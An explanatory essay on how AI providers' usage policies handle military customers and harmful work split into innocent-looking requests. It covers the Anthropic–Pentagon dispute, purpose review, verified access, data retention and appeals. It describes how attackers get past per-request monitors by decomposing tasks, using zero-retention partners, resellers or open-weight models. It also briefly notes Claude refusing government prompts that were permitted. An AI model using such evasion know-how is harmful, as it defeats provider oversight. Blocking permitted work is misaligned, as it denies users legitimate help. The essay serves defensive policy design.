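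Much of the public evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Two lawsuits revealed contract terms, private emails and the government's reasoning.

### What Anthropic allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic banned a China-based customer over directed-energy briefings, but similar briefings ordered by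 an American agency might well have been acceptable.

Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained off limits throughout. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He said today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule such weapons out for the future. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

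Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could review an account's whole history. If an office had built a prohibited surveillance programme from hundreds of ordinary searches, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from somebody else.

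### Claude and the Maven system

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage with software, and Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018, Google told reporters that its software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This described the software fairly, since labelling a truck in a video harms nobody, but it left out what the military might do after finding the truck. Finding a target is the first step of the kill chain. After thousands of employees protested, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025.

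Maven is now a targeting system built around software from Palantir, which also has a partnership with Anthropic. Public statements confirm only the outline of Claude's military role. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April 2026 order in which three federal judges wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". Neither statement explains what Claude did in a particular operation.

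In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, The Washington Post, also citing anonymous sources, reported that Maven had used Claude during planning for the US strikes on Iran. The system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

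If the report on Iran is accurate, Claude helped with much the same tasks as in the two-client example, including extracting places and putting them in order. The reports don't establish how much of this work was done by Claude and how much by other software in Maven. They also don't establish how many suggestions were wrong or how many officers rejected.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a wartime operation while talking to a software vendor. The federal court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. It found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the government banned the company that Anthropic did not object to the use.

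### What a limit on autonomous weapons leaves open

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of what the limit on such weapons would cover: Claude independently identifies a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for attack, and launches the strike. If an officer gives the final order instead, Claude can do every earlier step without crossing the limit.

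Of the six steps in the kill chain, the limit applies only to engaging. The AI can still find, fix and track targets, rank candidates and assess the damage, as long as a person approves the attack. This gap is deliberate, since Anthropic publicly supported such work.

The limit still has value. An officer may recognise a building as a clinic or know that friendly troops have moved, and somebody remains responsible for the decision. The protection this gives depends on how much time and information the officer has. If a system proposes 500 targets a day and five officers each spend ten hours reviewing them, they have six minutes per target. If it proposes 1,000 with the same five officers, they have three. The military complies with the limit in both cases, and would still comply at the 20 seconds per target that one officer reported for Lavender.

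The limit on mass surveillance raises the problem of decomposition more directly, because no single search, such as looking up one American's purchases, crosses it. Looking up everybody's purchases does, but neither Anthropic nor the court says how many people's purchases a user can look up before crossing the limit. Users could also cross it without meaning to, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude could lead to "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

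### How the dispute unfolded

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

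Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contracts from December to early March, and the emails became public at the end of June. In *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, Constantin (2026) concludes that the two men were arguing over who decides how the military uses AI, not over access to Claude. Amodei said his limits were based on how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

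On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

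The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close".

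Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, each with its own route to court. A judge in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. The final rulings in the two cases also went in opposite directions.

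| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic was a risk | The government gave no concrete reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion |
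| Whether the process was fair | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ, but they also read similar facts differently. The California court noted that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated past refusals of government tasks as evidence that Anthropic's built-in restrictions could stop Claude from working when the military needed it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude's design to block authorised work, according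 to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

That reasoning matters for anyone who designs safeguards against split-up attacks. A monitor that interrupts a customer assembling a target list would protect the public from the attackers in the two-client example. But if the same monitor might also apply to a military customer, the Pentagon could cite it as a reason to exclude the supplier. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

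### Appeals and the phase-out

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that seventeen former US officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal the California ruling.

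The Pentagon has been slow to remove Claude. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to do so, until the start of September, but the California injunction complicated the removal. On 11 September, the department was preparing to move the last of its classified work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Two weeks later, Huamani described the removal as still under way, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished.

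The answer also depends on what counts as finished. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. Contractors may also keep using Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system. The finished software could then run without Claude, like the air-defence targeting suite in Anthropic's September report.

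### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relies more on technical controls.

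| | Anthropic's terms before the ban | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Specified kinds of work, including foreign intelligence analysis | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
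| What the supplier can see | No prompts or risk scores | OpenAI runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | Outside both limits | Outside all three prohibitions |

OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself. The argument is plausible for a weapon that has to keep working when it loses its connection. It doesn't apply to the steps before a strike, because analysts can sort intelligence reports and rank sites from an office with a good connection.

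The cleared staff and classifiers give OpenAI a chance, which Anthropic lacked, to notice when many permitted tasks add up to a prohibited one. But OpenAI's staff would be looking for breaches of the contract, and a ranked list of foreign targets for an officer to review is not a breach. Outsiders can't check how well the controls work on a classified network. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its government business.

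The contract's wording is open to dispute. On 2 March, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance, but the new clauses cover only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, so they do not clearly cover the accidental collection that worried Anthropic. OpenAI also says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. But the clauses OpenAI published give a version date for only one policy, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement, but other military units that do intelligence work can still use the service.

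In September, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents about these arrangements through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that included warfighting, intelligence and logistics. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the terms have company engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance and targeting systems.

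These contracts are better evidence of a customer's purpose than any prompt, since the customer has put that purpose in writing. But the stated purposes are so broad that almost any military task would fit them. The government also blacked out much of the text, and only one of the released contracts covers work on classified networks.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president but not the head of an AI company, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. The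 California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions, but a commander under attack would have good reason to object even to asking for exceptions.

"All lawful uses" is a weak standard because the government writes many of the rules that determine what is lawful. Legal review also depends on the analysis that comes before it. A military lawyer relies on the target file to check a proposed strike against the law of armed conflict, so if an AI system has misidentified the building, the lawyer may apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong target.

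Anthropic argues that a supplier knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for work the product can't do safely. Neither court ordered the company to drop its limits. Both accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, but they disagreed about what else the Pentagon could do to a company that refused. But a refusal has less effect when competitors are willing to sell, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. It also has little effect if the supplier can't see whether the customer follows the terms.

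Critics of both positions worry that human approval can become a formality. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over weapons that operate without human approval, but the strongest criticism of Lavender concerned a system in which a person approved every strike. A lawful-use clause and a ban on full autonomy would both allow an officer to approve whatever is on the list. Anthropic's two limits and OpenAI's published clauses do not set a minimum review time or require the military to record how often officers reject a suggestion.

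### How Microsoft enforced a limit without reading content

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can sometimes act on how a military customer uses its services without seeing the customer's data. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Their sources said the unit had used the calls to help identify bombing targets in Gaza.

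Microsoft opened a review of its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and said it did not read the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing its rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians.

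Storing an audio file is as ordinary as translating a report, but Microsoft did not have to decide whether any particular recording had contributed to a strike. Its rule covered the whole programme, and it had enough evidence from outside and from its own records to apply that rule. But journalists provided the first evidence, after the unit had been using the service for years. Microsoft also kept providing other services to the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the original story.

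## How could a usage policy judge the purpose of the whole?

A usage policy can judge the purpose of the whole if it lets reviewers consider related requests together, ask what the work is for, and check the answer before imposing a serious penalty. Such a policy would catch attackers who reveal their plans or tell lies that a reviewer can disprove. It would still miss attackers who have a convincing cover story and send the same requests a flood-relief agency would send.

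Whoever writes the policy has to decide which requests to judge together, what the customer must have known, how directly the work must contribute to harm, what counts as evidence, and how to respond at each level of suspicion.

### Which requests to judge together

The most useful unit to judge is probably the project, meaning work that shares source material, a client or an intended product. A single request or session is too small when someone has split the work up, and everything an organisation does is usually too large. Reviewers may have to read across sessions and accounts to find a project, but they don't have to treat everything they read as part of it. If a consultancy maps flood damage for a charity and road access for an army, it has two projects, and doubts about one would not count against the other.

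A penalty may need to cover accounts that weren't used for the prohibited project. Anthropic describes a freelance team in Russia that used Claude to develop software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who judged those eight by their contents would have cleared them, but banning only the ninth would have let the team move the drone project to another account.

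### What the customer must know, and how close the work must be

Some people contribute to a harmful project without knowing it. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

A policy can allow for this by treating the work and the customer separately. The provider could stop work that serves a harmful end, whatever the customer knew, and ban only customers who knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

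The policy also needs a limit on how remote a contribution can be and still count. One possible test is whether the customer is doing the work for a particular harmful act or campaign. This resembles the "integral part" test in the law of armed conflict. Tools need separate treatment, because someone can build targeting software long before choosing a target.

### What counts as evidence

Besides the customer's requests and the AI's answers, a reviewer can use account details, public information about the customer's institution, and reports from outsiders. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the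 classifier had blocked every related exchange. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to AI models. The institute's name was a good reason to look more closely, though it did not prove that anyone intended harm, and Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone did.

Some evidence should be enough to start a review but not to decide it. Anthropic tells customers that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation, which is sensible because its safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. A policy should treat a document's language or the region it describes the same way. Relief agencies often work in places with armed groups, so a reviewer who gave location too much weight would keep suspecting the same honest customers.

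### How to respond at each level of suspicion

How much suspicion justifies a response depends on what the response costs an honest customer and how likely it is to prevent harm. Let $p$ be the probability that a customer is preparing an attack, $H$ the harm the attack would do, $e$ the chance that the response prevents it, and $C$ the cost of the same response to an honest customer. On average, the response does more good than harm if

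$$p\,e\,H > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C + eH}.$$

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as wrongly suspending an account, and a suspension prevents one attack in ten because most attackers go elsewhere. Then $eH$ is 1,000 times $C$, and suspension is justified once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. Asking a question might harm an honest customer a hundredth as much as a suspension would. Even if it prevented one attack in a hundred, it would be justified once $p$ exceeded about 0.01%.

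If 1 account in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier calculation about monitors, the starting probability is 0.001%. That is too low to justify either response, so the provider shouldn't question everyone who wants a list ranked. At the formula's 0.1% threshold for suspension, the provider would suspend about 1,000 accounts for each attacker among them, and 10,000 for each attack it prevented. Few customers would accept that, so a policy should require much stronger evidence for a suspension than the formula does. The table shows one way to do this.

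| What the reviewer has | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis with no sign of a harmful purpose | Do the work | Software |
| Work that would suit an attack, and signs that do not fit the customer's apparent business | Ask what it is for and who will receive it, and keep working | Software asks, a person reads the answer |
| An answer that nobody can confirm, or that conflicts with the requests | Pause the project and ask for references or documents | A trained reviewer |
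| A stated plan to cause harm, a proven lie about the purpose, or strong outside evidence | Suspend the customer's accounts, then ban the customer if the finding stands | Two reviewers |

An immediate threat to life would justify skipping steps. Otherwise, asking first gives an honest customer a chance to explain before losing access. But asking also warns an attacker, who may leave before investigators find the rest of the operation, so investigators sometimes have good reason to wait.

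### Asking for a purpose and checking the answer

OpenAI already makes a customer's stated purpose part of a contract in one field, biology. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must describe its research, which has to fit its institutional mission, and may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. Providing false or misleading information, or failing to report a change, is a material breach of the contract. OpenAI can demand more documents or end access without a refund.

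One objection to judging purpose is that attackers will lie about it. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, a China-based customer who used Claude to draft plans for an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the customer was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. The Moscow procurement manager said that some German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic's investigators compared the stated use of each purchase with the use they thought likely.

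However, a customer's lie can help the provider, because showing that a declaration is false may be easier than proving an attack. The reviewer needs to show only that the named hospital never ordered the magnetometers, without establishing which weapon they were for. The lie also breaks a rule, whatever the goods were for.

An answer that nobody checks is worth little, since an attacker can type "flood relief" as easily as an agency can. Suppose that 1 in 100 customers under review is harmful, and that the provider asks each for a reference it can confirm independently. If 90% of the honest customers and 10% of the harmful ones can supply one, then among 10,000 customers:

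| | Harmful | Honest | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Reference confirmed | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |
| Reference not confirmed | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

The check is useful, but 11 out of 12 customers who fail it are honest. They may belong to a small organisation with no website, or have a partner who doesn't answer email during a flood. A failed check should therefore lead to more investigation. Catching someone in a deliberate lie is much stronger evidence, because honest customers seldom have a reason to invent an employer or a client.

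The reviewer also has to distinguish lies from outdated answers. OpenAI's terms treat a failure to report a change as seriously as a false statement, which could be harsh on a laboratory whose research has changed. A general usage policy should let customers correct an outdated declaration without penalty, unless they left it uncorrected to hide something.

Identity checks make it harder to use an invented person or company. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an individual may have to show a physical government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie, while an organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. These checks can confirm that a person or company exists, but they can't rule out that the company is a front or that the person is planning an attack.

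### Verified access for sensitive work

For security work, Anthropic combines identity checks with questions about the job. Its *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes cybersecurity safeguards for approved customers at three levels. The usage policy still applies, and any request with stated malicious intent remains prohibited.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can get it | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
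| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and offensive tool development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

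Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence that it can verify independently. A testing firm might have an accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. This requirement ties permission to a specific job, since a respected tester could still attack a system without its owner's consent.

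Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to do security work for clients has to apply separately for each service, describing who operates the model and what the clients receive. In an earlier version of the program's page, Anthropic listed "who the work is ultimately for" among the factors it considers. It said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

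Biology programmes work in a similar way but are less open. In August 2026, Anthropic was blocking professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models. It had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to its more capable Mythos-class models. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

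Verified access depends on refusing the work by default. A provider can do this for exploit development, which few customers need, but not for translation, summaries and ranking, which almost everyone needs. It could restrict narrower tasks, such as continuously tracking a military unit or building software that ranks targets for a weapon, and make exceptions for verified customers.

Checks also take time that a relief agency may not have. Two days, which is quick for a security firm, is very slow during a flood. Some requirements would exclude new groups altogether, such as the rule that a small testing firm without other credentials must have been registered for at least a year. A provider could register relief organisations before an emergency and let established ones vouch for local partners.

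### Retention periods and private work

Reviewers can't connect requests that the provider has already deleted. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required business customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their data for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and explains that retention is needed because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. For other Claude models, the customer's existing agreement still governs data retention.

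A month of requests can reveal a company's legal strategy, a patient's illness or a reporter's sources. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Under its general rules for both businesses and consumers, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven.

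Retained data can also end up with a government. Anthropic notes that a US agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, though this request does not require the company to disclose it. Anthropic also notes that national security law gives the government ways to obtain content. For 2024, the company reported between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives. A reporter who investigates the government has reason to worry about this even if every reviewer at the AI company acts properly.

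Zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them, remove most of this risk. But they also help attackers hide their activity. The covert platform for life-science researchers used such a service to conceal its customers' content from Anthropic. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

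OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system that looks for patterns without giving the provider's staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the two companies started from opposite policies. OpenAI kept zero retention for its most advanced models and was testing a new monitoring method called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its earlier safety systems for zero-retention customers had examined each interaction separately. About two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* responded to complaints from regulated industries by announcing a system that customers could run with storage they controlled.

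| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who learns of a flag | Who can read the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or a cloud company, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, in cases such as a flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer | The customer's staff, with no Anthropic review required |
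| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity | The customer, unless it shares the content with OpenAI |

Anthropic's arrangement should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details or an employee is misusing the bank's account, because the bank wants to know. It is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, because a flag would tell the attackers that they had been detected. Anthropic says its usage policy and enforcement systems still apply to customers without retention, but its announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a flag. Anthropic could reasonably limit this option to organisations whose identity and business it has checked.

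OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, but a category and a severity level can't show whether a list of sites is for sending boats or dropping bombs. If the system flagged the relief agency, OpenAI would have to ask the agency to share its work. The agency could protect the people it is helping by choosing which documents to disclose, but an attacker could also choose the most innocent-looking ones.

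### A sample clause

A provider could put these choices into a short clause, which would add to its existing rules on weapons, surveillance and other subjects.

> *Author's illustration, not any provider's wording*
>
> 1. You may not use our services for work that you know will help someone carry out an act this policy prohibits, even if each request would be acceptable on its own. You count as knowing if you are aware that this is highly probable or deliberately avoid finding out.
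> 2. This rule covers work for a particular act or campaign, and tools designed for such acts. Dividing work into steps is not a violation in itself.
> 3. We may judge requests from the same project together, across sessions and linked accounts, for up to 30 days, or longer if we have already flagged them.
> 4. If a project's purpose is unclear, we may ask what it is for and who will receive the work. We may pause the project while we check, and stop it if it serves a prohibited act, even if you did not know this. Knowingly giving us a false answer violates this policy.
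> 5. Before we close an account under this rule, a person will review the evidence. We will tell you which project led to the decision, and someone who did not make that decision will consider any appeal.

Publishing the 30-day window would help attackers plan, but Anthropic already publishes its standard retention period. An attacker who makes six requests a month apart also needs at least five months for work that could have taken days. The window gives customers a clear limit on how far back a reviewer can look.

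Paragraph 2 also leaves gaps. The clause wouldn't cover the directed-energy briefings in Anthropic's report, because they helped a foreign military understand a weapon but were not for a particular attack. A provider that wanted to prohibit such work would need a separate rule about intelligence customers, like OpenAI's approval requirement. Widening the clause to cover general military knowledge would also affect historians, think tanks and defence reporters.

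### The relief agency and the attackers

The clause prohibits the attackers' work and permits the agency's, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart when both send the same six requests. Without other clues, the provider should do the work for both. Refusing both would deny help to the people in the flood and probably wouldn't stop the attackers for long.

Suppose the agency then asks something that raises a doubt, such as when each site has the fewest guards. The question could still be innocent, since relief convoys also need to know about checkpoints. The provider asks what the briefing is for and who will receive it. The agency names its director, the affected district and a partner organisation, and a reviewer contacts the partner using details from a public register, not those the agency supplied. Meanwhile, the agency can continue its other work.

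If the attackers claim to be the same agency, the provider can expose the lie by calling the agency's real office, then suspend them without proving that they planned an attack. If they have instead spent a year running a front organisation with a plausible website and a real charity as its partner, they may pass the review, and the reviewer will have helped them despite making a reasonable decision.

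### The procurement manager

The Moscow procurement manager's briefings openly described evading European trade controls. If the provider's policy prohibits that, the briefings satisfy the knowledge requirement in paragraph 1, and a reviewer who reads them with the requests for quotes can connect the plan to particular goods. The reviewer could also check the stated biomedical use for the magnetometers with the supposed customer.

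The same manager had a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. If the manager worked in a country that Anthropic serves, judging each project separately would let a reviewer stop the disguised purchases without deciding whether the hospital was objectionable. The reviewer might still close the whole account because the manager had knowingly used it to deceive suppliers.

A more careful manager would write the briefings without AI. The reviewer would then see only emails that avoid naming the final recipient. Some honest buyers also withhold the name to protect a commercial secret, so the reviewer would have enough evidence to ask who will receive the goods, but not enough for a ban.

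### The journalist with public photographs

A journalist wants to work out from public photographs where a military unit was on the day soldiers killed civilians in a village. This uses the same skills as the "fix" step of a kill chain. Anthropic's ban on tracking people exempts journalism that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. The sample clause also permits the journalist's work, because it is not for an attack and the journalist has no reason to think it will help someone carry one out.

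If the journalist asks where the unit is today, the answer could help someone strike it, and anyone can claim to be a journalist. The actor who compiled handbooks on US naval forces also worked from public photographs and their captions. Before locating the unit, the provider could reasonably ask what the story is about and when it will appear. Many freelancers have no press card, so the provider could accept an editor's confirmation, earlier articles or a reference from a press-freedom group.

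The provider should not require identification for the older photographs. A reporter in a country that jails journalists may be safer if no company holds their passport details next to a record of what they are investigating. This rule also lets a soldier's enemies study past movements, which may reveal habits. But old positions are less useful for an attack than current ones, and war crimes investigators depend on them.

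### Human review and appeals

Judging a purpose requires people with time and relevant knowledge. In the three cases, a reviewer may have to recognise a sensible relief plan, understand trade controls or contact an editor. The number of enforcement decisions makes this difficult. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 690,000 it reported for the same period of 2025.

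| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | about 3% | about 11% |

These figures cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often Anthropic misjudges a customer's purpose. Nor do they show how many bans were mistaken, since only a few per cent of banned users appealed, and some honest people may have given up or opened an account elsewhere. But a provider that reversed 42,000 bans in six months should expect to make mistakes when it infers a purpose from scattered requests.

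An appeal is useful only if the customer knows what to explain. If the provider tells the relief agency that it was concerned about the agency's ranking of sites in the northern district, the agency can respond with the delivery records. It wouldn't know to send them if the provider said only that it had broken the usage policy. The provider can identify the project without revealing which signals its software uses.

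### What one provider cannot see

Even a thorough review covers only what reaches the provider through accounts it can link. Someone may use several identities, or buy access through a reseller that mixes requests from many customers. Someone may also divide the work between companies. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models even when each model is safe on its own.

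Attackers can use open-weight models to do the most revealing work on their own computers, where a supplier can't see it. A supplier may also be unable to see how its models are used on classified military networks. A contract with the sample clause would bind a military customer, but the supplier would depend on audits, leaks or the customer's own reports to learn of a violation.

Because of these limits, a clean record gives a provider only weak evidence of innocence. An account that contains only translations may belong to someone who needs nothing else, or to someone who ranks the results elsewhere. But treating a clean record as suspicious would be absurd, because nearly every honest account has one.

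### Sharing information and duties to report

Providers can fill some of the gaps by warning one another. When Anthropic found that people developing weapons also worked on other companies' platforms, it shared its findings with those companies so they could act too. After investigating the covert biology platform, it informed the affected AI companies and government authorities and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed requests to Claude.

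This kind of sharing starts only after one company has found something wrong. Companies could pool all their customers' requests to look for attacks split across their services, but that would expose millions of private conversations to more companies and governments. Sharing account identifiers and a short reason after an investigation is more proportionate.

A warning can also spread a mistake. If three providers ban the relief agency because one of them misread its briefing, winning one appeal won't restore its access to the other two. Each recipient should check its own evidence before acting, as members of the child-protection programme Lantern do. The provider that sent the warning should tell the others if it reverses its decision.

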